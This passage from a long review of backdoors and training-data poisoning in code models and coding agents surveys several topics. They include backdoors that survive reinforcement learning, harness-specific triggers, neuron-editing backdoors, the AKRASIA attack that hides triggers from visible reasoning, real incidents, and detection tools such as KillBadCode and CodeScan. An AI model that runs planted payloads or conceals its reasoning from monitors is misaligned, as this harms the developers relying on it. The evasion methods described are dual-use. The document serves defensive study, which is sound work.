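The smaller model regained more than it had lost on one benchmark and over half of its loss on the other. The larger model regained almost nothing. Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all" of the loss, but for the larger model this is true only if tasks that timed out are excluded. A user waiting for an answer would count those tasks as failures. Without them, the larger model scored 57.8 on TerminalBench-Lite, compared with 51.3 for the original.

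The researchers also argue that a poisoned model can outperform the original, which would give people a reason to download it. The smaller model did so on TerminalBench-Lite, but the comparison favours it because its reinforcement learning used the same harness as the benchmarks, and the original model had not been trained in that harness. An honest publisher could presumably get a similar improvement without a backdoor. The attacker still benefits, because a downloader sees only the higher score.

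Reinforcement learning left the backdoor intact. For the payload that reports the user's commands, the backdoor's success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. This agrees with what Zhan and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues found.

### What the model's reasoning gives away

Current coding agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and in the poisoned recordings this reasoning mentioned the trigger and the payload. When the researchers removed those passages from the training data, the success rate in the unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one.

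A person or program that reads the reasoning could therefore catch this version of the attack, if the harness shows or records it. Tran and colleagues' models also wrote a short reasoning step before the vulnerable code, but the attacker's setup hid it from the developer. Syros and colleagues expect that better training could make the open admission unnecessary. They cite work by Severi and others in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless.

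*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) shows another way visible reasoning can mislead. The attacker intercepts a developer's prompt, for example through a dishonest service that offers to improve prompts, and adds a trigger, worked examples and instructions, leaving the model unchanged. The paper calls this a backdoor, but it is closer to prompt injection.

AKRASIA's contribution is to conceal the attack with added instructions, which can make the model leave the trigger out of its explanation or give a plausible reason for the malicious code. The researchers tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and report average success rates of up to 99.34%. They also report that the attack hid its trigger and reasoning from human readers in up to 80% of settings. Only two developers took part in that test, with 35 samples, so the 80% figure is very uncertain.

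### One backdoor in several harnesses

Syros and colleagues made their poisoned recordings in Claude Code but also tested the finished models in two other harnesses, the open-source Pi and OpenAI's Codex. These are the average success rates at the higher poison rate.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

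The backdoor carried over better to Pi than to Codex because Pi's tool for running commands resembles Claude Code's. Codex uses a different request structure, and the models often failed to produce the payload in it. In cli-spinners, neither model ever succeeded in Codex. To make a backdoor work everywhere, an attacker would probably need recordings from several harnesses.

An attacker may also want a backdoor that works in only one harness. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to run the payload only if the keyword appeared and the harness offered a tool found only in Claude Code. With that tool present, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of cases for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. It never succeeded when they removed the tool or ran the models in Pi. A security team that tested such a model in a different harness from the one its developers use would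 miss the backdoor, even if it had guessed the keyword.

### Lazarus: editing neurons directly

Microsoft has also demonstrated Lazarus, a backdoor technique that needs no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker edits fewer than ten of a model's neurons. The attacker picks rarely active neurons and changes their weights so that they detect a trigger and force the model to output a command, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one test, reported in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, an agent repaired a web server normally for three turns, then met a common error message and issued a command to download and run an outside script. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a stolen account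 could provide, so a company's own models are at risk as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique.

### Advice for people who download models

In *Trained to betray*, which Microsoft published two days after Lazarus, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned training datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on Kerkoporta, which recommends checking where a model came from, screening its behaviour in the harness where it will be used, and limiting what the agent can do.

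With Lazarus, Microsoft gave the more specific advice that users compare every copy of a model with its supposed original, before first use and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits, but reliable detection required the original weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs. He added that an attacker could design a backdoor to evade the scanner.

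This comparison would probably not expose the models of Tran and colleagues or Syros and colleagues. Both teams planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so the changes should look much like those in any other fine-tuned model. Scanners check for other signs of a backdoor, but Microsoft itself says no scan can prove a model safe. Getting the model from its original developer avoids altered copies but doesn't protect against poison in that developer's own training data.

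Microsoft's other recommendations, which limit the damage whatever the cause, are to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in an isolated environment, restrict network connections and require a person's approval for risky tool calls. Against the three payloads in Kerkoporta, isolation could confine the deletion to a disposable copy of the project, and network restrictions could block the reports to the attacker and the remote control. In two of the three attacks, a person asked to approve the malicious command could overlook it because it arrives alongside the work they requested.

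## 2024–2026: What has been found outside the laboratory

Researchers running an experiment know what they planted, but investigators outside the laboratory start with a stolen wallet, a strange test result or a malicious file and have to work out whether anyone poisoned a model at all. The table compares the best-known cases.

| Case | Did someone change a model's training data? | Was the aim to influence a model? | Did a model's output change? | Was anyone harmed? |
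|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through code from ChatGPT, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | ChatGPT reportedly suggested a scam address | One user reported losing $2,500 |
| Audit of scam addresses in models' code, 2025 | Scammers' pages probably got into it | No evidence of this | 4.24% of the code contained malicious addresses | None shown |
| DeepSeek-R1 and political words, 2025 | No sign of planted files | Probably not | Yes, the code was vulnerable more often | None shown |
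| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Unknown | Yes | No evidence of this | None known |
| Miasma worm, 2026 | No | No, it attacked developers' tools | No | GitHub disabled 73 repositories, and some customers may have downloaded infected files |
| Tampered Claude Code extension, 2026 | No | No, it attacked developers' computers | No | Up to 5,000 users affected |

### A theft through suggested code

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader known online as r_ocky.eth asked ChatGPT to write a bot for Pump.fun, a website for creating novelty tokens on the Solana blockchain. The code sent his private key, the secret that controls a wallet, to a fraudulent API (an online interface that programs send requests to). His wallet was empty within 30 minutes of his using the API, according to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. heise online's *ChatGPT: Code with fraudulent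 API costs programmers 2500 US dollars* reports that he had used his main wallet and blamed his own haste.

Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, publicised the case and warned of "AI code poisoning", by which he meant harmful code injected into training data. In *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, Azuma (2024) also asked whether people can trust AI trained on contaminated data.

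The public evidence about the theft is mainly the victim's own account, which isn't enough to establish how ChatGPT came to suggest the scam address. A scammer might have published example code in the hope that a model would learn the address. But scammers also write documentation to fool human programmers, and a crawler could have collected it even if the scammer never had a model in mind. ChatGPT could also have found the address on the web while answering, in which case the training data played no part.

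### Scam2Prompt: how often models suggest malicious addresses

To test whether the Solana case was an isolated event, the *Scam2Prompt* audit (Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often commercially deployed models put malicious web addresses into code when a developer asks for something harmless.

The audit starts with the address of a known scam site. A language model identifies what the site claims to offer and writes requests that an ordinary developer might make for the same kind of service. The requests contain nothing malicious. The researchers then give them to the models under test and check the web addresses in the resulting code. They identify malicious addresses using services that track dangerous sites. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, lists these services as Google Safe Browsing, SecLookup and ChainPatrol.

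Across four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, an average of 4.24% of the generated programs contained a malicious web address. This figure applies only to requests modelled on scam sites, so a developer who asks for a sorting routine or a web form faces a much smaller risk. Chen and colleagues counted only web addresses, however, and expect the total rate of malicious code to be higher. The tracking services will also miss some scam sites, particularly new ones.

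The researchers then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code and tried them on seven models released in 2025, which produced malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of the requests. Because the requests were chosen for having made all four older models fail, any model not involved in the choice would be likely to do better, so the lower rates do not necessarily show a great improvement. The rates also do not describe everyday use, since these were the most dangerous requests the audit had found. The review gives slightly different numbers, 1,559 requests and rates of 12.7% to 43.8%, which may come from another version of the paper.

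This is the best evidence so far that malicious material from the open web ends up in the code that commercial models write. It is much weaker evidence that anyone deliberately poisoned a model, though the result is the same for a developer who runs the code. Scam sites need human visitors, so their owners have reason to publish addresses widely whether or not models learn from them. In some cases, a model may have made up a plausible address that a scammer had also thought of, as can happen with package names.

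If scammers' pages influence models by accident, an attacker who wrote pages for that purpose might have more success, though the audit didn't test this.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The American security company CrowdStrike found behavior that looks more like a backdoor. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. These subjects were irrelevant to the programming task.

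CrowdStrike first gave DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models straightforward programming requests to measure each model's baseline rate of vulnerable code (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). DeepSeek-R1's code was often about as good as its competitors'. When CrowdStrike added the sensitive words, DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code rose by nearly 50% (Underhill, 2025, *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*). This is a relative increase, so a model that wrote vulnerable code for 20 requests in 100 would do so for about 30.

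The behaviour partly fits the definition of a backdoor, because a particular kind of text in the input makes the payload more likely. But someone must also have planted a backdoor, which CrowdStrike considers unlikely here. Its alternative explanation, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, is that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply with Chinese rules that require AI systems to avoid illegal or politically sensitive content. That training could have given the model an unintended association with words such as "Falun Gong" that also affects the code it writes.

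CrowdStrike suggests that this may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. If DeepSeek-R1 learned to treat certain groups as bad or forbidden, it might also write worse code for programs meant for them. This remains a hypothesis, because testing it would require a version of the model without the political training.

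The small size of the effect is also evidence against a deliberate backdoor. Tran and colleagues' formatting trigger, for example, made a Qwen model produce the planted flaws about ten to thirty times as often. Someone who wanted to sabotage code for particular users could presumably have achieved much more than a 50% increase. This argument isn't decisive, however, because a weak effect is harder to notice.

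News reports in September 2025 had already described the experiment, saying that DeepSeek produced flawed code or refused outright if the intended user belonged to a disfavoured group. The OECD's AI incident monitor counts the finding as an incident involving indirect harm in its entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). But the entry describes only what "could" happen if someone used the code, and identifies no one who was harmed.

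### Poison Fountain: an open campaign against AI crawlers

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an openly announced effort to poison AI training data. It asks website owners to link to pages full of incorrect material, so that crawlers collecting training data will follow the links. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes the founders as people directly involved in developing AI who want to expose its weaknesses. The project's own statement, discussed on Hacker News under the title *Poison Fountain*, presents AI as a danger and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

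By April, a Reddit community aimed to supply crawlers with one terabyte of poisoned data a day by the end of 2026, according to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026). The data includes code that looks correct at first glance but contains subtle errors. The article presents the campaign as retaliation against AI companies whose crawlers overload small websites and ignore robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should not access.

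A terabyte of text is very roughly 250 billion tokens, so at a terabyte a day, four days' supply would exceed the 913 billion distinct tokens in StarCoder2's training data. But that rate was only a target, and the data would still have to get through filtering and de-duplication. Because the campaign is public, developers can also look for its pages and exclude them.

Even if much of Poison Fountain's material got through, broken code fails ordinary tests, while code with a planted vulnerability usually passes them. Many developers now use reinforcement learning to reward code that passes tests, which should counteract a habit of writing broken code. Poison Fountain also has no trigger, so its errors compete with every correct example of the same task. Degrading a model this way is therefore probably harder than planting a backdoor with a few hundred documents, though no experiment has compared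 the two on this kind of data.

There appears to be no published evidence that Poison Fountain has made any model worse. Such evidence would be hard to get, because models make subtle programming mistakes anyway, and a developer would have to train a second model without the campaign's pages for comparison. If a model repeated an error found only on those pages, that error would be easier to trace. In the Hacker News discussion, one sceptic doubted that leading AI companies would give up because of the campaign. Another reader replied that making AI worse even temporarily would give people time for other action.

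### What Amazon and Google report

Companies that track criminals and government hackers describe attacks on the software around models much more than attacks on training data. In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, a post last updated in August 2026, Amazon Web Services attributes the hijacking of several npm packages to one North Korean group, with medium confidence. The packages include debug and chalk, compromised in September 2025, and axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week and was compromised in March 2026.

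In each of these three cases, hackers tricked a trusted maintainer into giving them access and then published a malicious update. Anyone whose software automatically fetched the latest version received it, whether a person or a coding agent had chosen the package. The debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to the security company Wiz, as cited by AWS.

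AWS also discusses attacks that depend on AI, but with less evidence. It calls slopsquatting, the registration of package names that models invent, an emerging technique and gives no example of a victim. It expects attackers to increasingly hide instructions in packages, a form of prompt injection meant to make an AI system reviewing the code approve it or skip a file. The post doesn't mention poisoned training data.

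AWS reports that some attackers publish useful packages and maintain them honestly for weeks or months, then abuse the trust they have gained to spread malware. Attackers could build a popular repository in the same way and use it to poison a model, but AWS does not report that any have done so.

Google's threat researchers published *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) in September. According to the summary in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026), the report describes a financially motivated group that Google calls UNC6780. The group's malware, Dustmaker, steals credentials, some of them from the memory of machines that build and publish software for GitHub projects. The credentials from those machines let the group publish altered packages that pass automated trust checks.

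Dustmaker also creates or changes files in the hidden folders where coding assistants keep material about a project. Developers are used to seeing such files appear and may not check them. UNC6780 also collects login details for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Google thinks assistants have probably made the problem worse by speeding up development, which leaves less time to examine third-party packages.

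Other criminals stole AI models, prompts and source code during the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. Mitchell (2026) adds in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that attackers steal access to paid AI services and cloud computing. Copying a model doesn't change the one its owner uses. An intruder who could also write to the stored weights might be able to plant a backdoor like Microsoft's Lazarus, but the thefts Coker describes were for espionage or extortion.

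### Planted files and tampered tools

News reports often use "poisoned" for any malicious file that reaches a coding agent, which makes training-data poisoning seem more common than the evidence supports. One example is Miasma, a self-spreading program. According to StepSecurity's analysis, an attacker used a contributor's account in June 2026 to add configuration files to a Microsoft repository called durabletask, and these files ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or editor. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos* reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within two minutes, and that Microsoft later restored them and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded infected content. The files worked immediately because a program on the developer's computer executed their instructions, so an unpoisoned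 model offered no protection. TrapDoor, a campaign that planted files for agents to read, also targeted the agents' input rather than their training. Removing the files stops this kind of attack, but the developer still has to deal with any malware that has already run. Such files would become training-data poison only if a crawler later collected them and a model learned to reproduce them.

Attackers can also tamper with the tool itself. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a fake version of Anthropic's extension for code editors, which was available to users of the editor Cursor for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. As soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had asked the model for anything, malicious code added the attacker's key to the keys accepted for remote login and sent back details about the machine.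 The model was unchanged, and "backdoor" here has its older meaning of a hidden way into a computer.

Cursor said no more than 5,000 users were affected. On most Mac and Windows computers, the extension lacked the permissions to turn on remote login, so the attacker may not have been able to get in. Even so, the incident exposed more people to a working attack than any known case of poisoned training data.

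### No confirmed case, and how much that means

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a widely used code model through its training data. The closest reports are demonstrations. In one, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The demonstration shows how cheaply someone could prepare a bad model for download, but because she controlled the fine-tuning herself, it doesn't show that an outsider could get ten such examples into another company's training data.

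The lack of a known case is reassuring only to the extent that people would recognise one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the estimated chance that a widely used model has been poisoned is 20%. If outsiders would recognise 90% of such cases, hearing of none should reduce that estimate to about 2%. If they would recognise only 10%, it should fall only to about 18%. There are good reasons to think the real recognition rate is closer to the lower figure.

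Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. A model poisoned without a trigger would produce the payload more often, but a few more unsafe template calls would hardly stand out among the mistakes that clean models make.

Suppose a thief then exploits one of those calls. The company's investigators would find the vulnerable line and repair it. They might learn that an assistant had suggested it, if anyone had kept a record, but they would have little reason to ask where the model had learned it. A method exists for tracing a bad suggestion to the training files behind it, but it requires the fine-tuning data, which commercial developers rarely disclose.

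Finding the file wouldn't prove an attack either, because it could be an honest programmer's mistake. An investigator would also need evidence of intent, such as many similar files from connected accounts. In the Solana case, there was a victim, but nobody has established a route from the scammer to the model. CrowdStrike had access to DeepSeek-R1's weights and could repeat its tests as often as it liked, but it could still offer only a plausible explanation of the model's behaviour.

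The lack of public reports is some evidence against the cruder attacks. If a popular model often told ordinary users to download a script from the same unfamiliar address, someone would probably have noticed and published it. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a backdoor aimed at one company, or against a model that has been poisoned to suggest a common flaw slightly more often than it otherwise would.

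## 2021–2026: Detecting poisoned files, models and suggestions

People who use a commercial code assistant can't inspect its training data, so only the model's developer can look for poison before training. Outsiders can test the finished model or check the code it suggests. Researchers have built defences for each stage, most of which rely on assumptions about how the attacker works.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

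Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both borrowed from research on image recognition, look for signs of poisoning inside a trained model. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then runs every training example through it to get a vector of internal values, called a representation, for each one. If the model has learned to react to a trigger, examples that contain the trigger should have similar representations, whatever else is in them.

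Activation clustering uses the k-means algorithm to sort the representations into two groups by similarity. If one group is very small, the defender removes it as probable poison. The spectral signatures method finds the direction *v* in which the representations vary most. It gives an example with representation *h* the score ((*h* − *m*) · *v*)², where *m* is the average representation, and the defender removes the examples with the highest scores. This works only if the trigger causes the largest variation in the representations.

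Both methods have done badly on code. Schuster and colleagues (2021) found them largely ineffective at detecting planted files. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, tested them on four other tasks, including finding defects and searching for code, and both missed most of the poison. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, found that k-means missed 67% to 91% of the files that taught a completion model the unsafe Flask call, depending on the attack.

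In *Securing Code Understanding*, however, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a planted trigger did shift the representations of code in a poisoned CodeBERT, by an average distance of 0.34 in the first layer and 7.82 in the twelfth and last. The methods may fail because pieces of code also differ in length, purpose and style. If only 1% of the examples are poisoned, k-means can easily split the data by one of those differences instead. An attacker who expects such a check could make the planted files as varied as ordinary code.

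### KillBadCode: tokens that look out of place

KillBadCode, a method by Sun, Chen and colleagues, is based on the assumption that an inserted trigger makes code less natural, meaning harder to predict from other code. It doesn't require training a model on the suspect data.

1. The defender trains a very simple language model on a small number of clean snippets. It predicts each token from the three before it.
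2. KillBadCode measures how well this model predicts a suspect snippet, then deletes one token at a time and measures again.
3. If deleting a token makes the snippet easier to predict, KillBadCode records the improvement for that token.
4. It adds up each token's improvements across the whole dataset and treats the tokens with the highest totals as parts of a trigger.
5. It removes every snippet that contains one of them.

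Adding up the improvements matters because harmless tokens can look odd in a single snippet. In one snippet, deleting the ordinary token `hex` improved the prediction more than deleting the trigger `rb`, but deleting `rb` helped far more across the whole dataset.

KillBadCode found all the poisoned examples in 20 combinations of attack and task, and wrongly flagged an average of 8.30% of the clean ones. At the 1% poison rate used in these tests, filtering a dataset of 10,000 snippets would remove all 100 poisoned ones and about 820 clean ones. A developer with plenty of data might accept that loss.

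Larger language models did worse than the simple one. On one dataset, the simple model wrongly flagged 3.81% of clean snippets, while CodeLlama flagged 92.87% and took 21 hours instead of 20 minutes. The researchers attribute this to large models using much more of the surrounding code to make their predictions, so a single odd token changes them less.

The tests used triggers that an attacker had inserted into existing code, such as a strange variable name or a line that never runs. They didn't cover poisoned code completion. A naturally occurring trigger, such as Tran and colleagues' formatting style, might not look out of place, and poisoning without a trigger has no inserted token to find. An attacker could also write a trigger to fit its surroundings. In a small comparison by Sun, Chen and colleagues, lines that never run made code harder to predict when an attacker had inserted them,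 but not when the original programmer had written them.

### CodeScan: trying out first tokens

A user or company that receives a finished model has no training files to filter. CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues published at the ACM CCS conference in November 2026, only needs to send the model prompts and read its answers, so it can also test a model that runs on someone else's server. It doesn't need the trigger because it supplies possible first tokens of the payload itself, and a poisoned model that is given the right first token will probably write the rest.

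1. The defender chooses a type of flaw and collects 20 harmless prompts, each cut off just before a call where that flaw could occur.
2. CodeScan adds the same candidate token to the end of every prompt and lets the model continue.
3. It converts each line of the answers into a syntax tree, replaces names and values with placeholders, and groups answers that have the same structure.
4. If the answers have little structure in common, it moves on to the next token. Otherwise, it rebuilds the most typical version of the recurring code.
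5. It asks a language model, GPT-5 mini in the main tests, whether this code contains the chosen flaw. If so, it reports the model as poisoned.

In the Flask example, one version of the payload begins with `with`, which in Python can introduce a line that opens a file. When CodeScan adds this word to each of the 20 prompts, a poisoned model tends to write code that opens a template file and passes it to the unsafe call. The code has the same structure across outputs, although the file names differ.

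CodeScan keeps a structure if it appears in more than five answers and at least twice as often as the next most common one. In less clear cases, it calculates the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers with structure *i*. Entropy is highest when all structures are equally common. If 20 answers were spread evenly over ten structures, CodeScan would drop the token, but if 16 had the same structure, it would check that code for the flaw.

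### CodeScan's results, and why BAIT fails on code

An earlier scanner, BAIT, also tries out first tokens but looks for answers that match token by token. This works for chatbots that repeat a fixed sentence. In code, the same payload can contain different file and variable names, so BAIT may miss it. BAIT can also mistake repetitive but harmless code for a payload. For example, when it adds the word `month` to different prompts, a clean model may list January, February and March every time.

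Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The poisoned models suggested code that made the unsafe Flask call, turned off certificate validation, or opened a server to connections from every network. The attacks ranged from the open attack to CodeBreaker, with and without triggers. The table covers the 111 smaller models, 84 of which were poisoned.

| | CodeScan | BAIT |
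|---|---|---|
| Payload recovered when given the right first token | 82 of 84 models | 36 of 84 models |
| F1 score for each of the three flaws | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.24, 0.06, 0.22 |
| False alarms on clean models | 7.41% | 70.37% |
| Average time per poisoned model | 58 minutes | 4.5 hours |

An F1 score combines the share of poisoned models that a scanner detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The scores here cover only the poisoned models, where an alarm counted as correct if the scanner recovered the planted flaw. CodeScan's average of 0.98 therefore doesn't include its false alarms on clean models. Its false-alarm rate on clean models is imprecise, since it appears to come from two alarms among 27 models.

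The main limitation is that the defender must choose in advance which flaw to scan for. A scan for cross-site scripting won't find a model poisoned to suggest weak encryption. Checking for more flaws takes longer and produces more false alarms. If each check had a 7.41% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, scanning a clean model for ten flaws would produce at least one false alarm about 54% of the time.

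Much of CodeScan's accuracy comes from the language model that judges the code. When the researchers skipped the structural comparison and had GPT-5 mini judge all the answers, the average F1 score was still 0.96, but the scan took three times as long. They also helped that version by giving it the right first token if time ran out.

Yan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade CodeScan by planting less poison. They varied the amount for one flaw and one model, and CodeScan recovered the payload even when the attack rarely worked. They also planted three differently written versions of the payload in a single model. CodeScan found two of them, and finding one is enough to reject the model. Using three versions also weakened the attack, and the two disguised ones seldom appeared. A simpler way to evade the scan is to choose a flaw that the defender hasn't listed. An attacker could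 also use a payload that depends on other code in the developer's file. CodeScan's two failures in the table were models poisoned with TrojanPuzzle, whose missing word did not appear in the harmless prompts.

### Microsoft's scanner and other searches for triggers

Microsoft's February 2026 scanner for open-weight models works in the opposite direction, by looking for the trigger first. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract memorised examples from the model and picks out recurring text as possible triggers. It ranks these by measuring how each one changes the model's output and the working of its attention mechanism.

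The defender doesn't have to name the trigger or the payload, and the scan requires no further training. For models trained to write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases. It is mainly suited to triggers with fixed text, may miss those that vary or depend on context, and can't guarantee that a model is clean.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a poisoned model's trigger appears in text the model generates freely. Obsessive talk about a fictional series, such as Harry Potter, activated the model's backdoor. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have activated it. The experiment covered one backdoor unrelated to programming and tested the idea behind the scanner, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that an attacker could avoid the scan by using a broad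 topic or a style, such as Tran and colleagues' formatting, as the trigger.

Another approach is to read the trigger from the model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports finding an exact word or word fragment from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The tests used two small models, GPT-2-medium and one with 360 million parameters. Khilar also warns that if a method chooses which weights to read by their size, an attacker can change those sizes to mislead it.

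### Triggers that nobody planted

Finding text that changes a model's behaviour doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported such text in models fine-tuned on clean data. They call these cases "natural backdoors", and found them with a program that searches for words that push the model towards a chosen answer when used as a variable or function name.

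Names found this way changed the model UniXcoder's answer in an average of 68% of cases when it decided whether C code contained a defect. The effect was much weaker when models summarized code, averaging 5.4% for a small StarCoder model and 7.1% for a small DeepSeek model.

In one search for code that reads credentials from a file, changing the variable name `path` to `filename` moved an insecure snippet containing a hard-coded secret key from sixth to second place. In the training data, `filename` was unusually common in code whose description contained "file", so the model had learned to connect the two. Removing `filename` from a longer trigger weakened the trigger much more than removing other words did, while changing the training settings made little difference. These results suggest that the cause was an accidental pattern in the data.

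Many of these "natural" triggers are strings of words that no programmer would choose. None of the tests involved writing insecure code, but they do show that a scanner may find a working trigger in a clean model. In the defect-finding tests, planted triggers worked almost every time, so a strong effect is better evidence of an attack than a weak one. But accidental triggers can also have strong effects, as the UniXcoder results show. CodeScan's alarms call for similar caution, because a model can learn a vulnerable structure from careless programmers.

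Filtering the data doesn't reliably solve the problem, because there are no planted files to remove. Filtering with KillBadCode lowered UniXcoder's rate only from 68% to 62.5% and made CodeBERT's result worse. Further training aimed at the discovered triggers worked better, reducing the rate to 1.2% for UniXcoder and from 37.7% to 1.9% for CodeBERT.

Attackers could also use natural backdoors without poisoning anything. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5, searched that model for triggers, and tried three of them on GPT-3.5. One worked in 12% of cases, and the other two failed.

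### Checking the code as it appears

Developers can protect themselves by checking the code a model suggests, even if they don't know whether the model is poisoned. Static analysis of these suggestions can catch the payloads of Covert and TrojanPuzzle but often misses CodeBreaker's.

Newer language models are much better at finding such disguised flaws than the version of GPT-4 that CodeBreaker was built to evade. Yan and colleagues tested three models on 300 pieces of vulnerable code, half disguised to evade static analysis and half to evade GPT-4. The table shows how often each model found the flaw. In the open-ended check, the model could name up to three flaws of its choice.

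| Model | Static analysis evasion, open-ended check | GPT-4 evasion, open-ended check | GPT-4 evasion, asked about the specific flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 88.67% | 100.00% |

All the code in this test was vulnerable, so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The attacker can also use a newer model to prepare the disguise. When the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite code until GPT-5 no longer found the flaw, CodeScan still recovered the payload from the one model tested, which had been trained on that code.

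A security test that tries a specific attack can expose a flaw that ordinary tests miss, but someone has to think of that attack first. Guarding against payloads that act on the developer's own computer requires a sandbox (an isolated environment) and limits on network access.

| Payload | Static analysis | Ordinary tests | Sandbox | Network limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known unsafe call | Catches it if a rule exists | Usually miss it | No help once the code is in the product | Little help once the code is in the product |
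| Disguised unsafe call | Often misses it | Usually miss it | No help once the code is in the product | Little help once the code is in the product |
| Command that deletes files | Misses it unless the tool also checks commands | Run too late | Limits the loss to files inside it | No help |
| Command that downloads and runs a script | Misses it unless the tool also checks commands | Run too late | Keeps the script away from other files | Block the download from unapproved addresses |
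| Malicious package | Misses it if the tool reads only the suggested code | Usually miss it | Contains it until someone installs it elsewhere | Block contact with unapproved addresses |

An attacker who expects these limits could host a script at an address that many companies allow, or delay a package's malicious code until it runs outside the sandbox. Checking package names and ages can block some malicious packages before installation.

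Someone who runs an open-weight model can also monitor its internal values for signs that a backdoor has become active. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple detectors of this kind, tested on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, ranked a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. These detectors might fail on a different kind of model, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

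### CodeTracer: from a bad suggestion to the training files

If someone reports a bad suggestion, the model's developer can try to find the training files that caused it. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for this purpose and published it in July 2026. It needs the fine-tuning data, the prompt and the model's answer.

CodeTracer first uses a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to describe the unsafe behaviour in a form that doesn't depend on details such as variable names. It then compares the unsafe code with every function in the training data and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

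The researchers collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but most of their searches covered a random sample of 80,000 clean files plus the poisoned files. They used 20 poisoned files for each attack, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle. In tests of eight attacks and three flaws, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The attacks had success rates of 17% to 89% before the search and at most 3% after the researchers removed the files it found. In a larger test with eight million clean files, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files.

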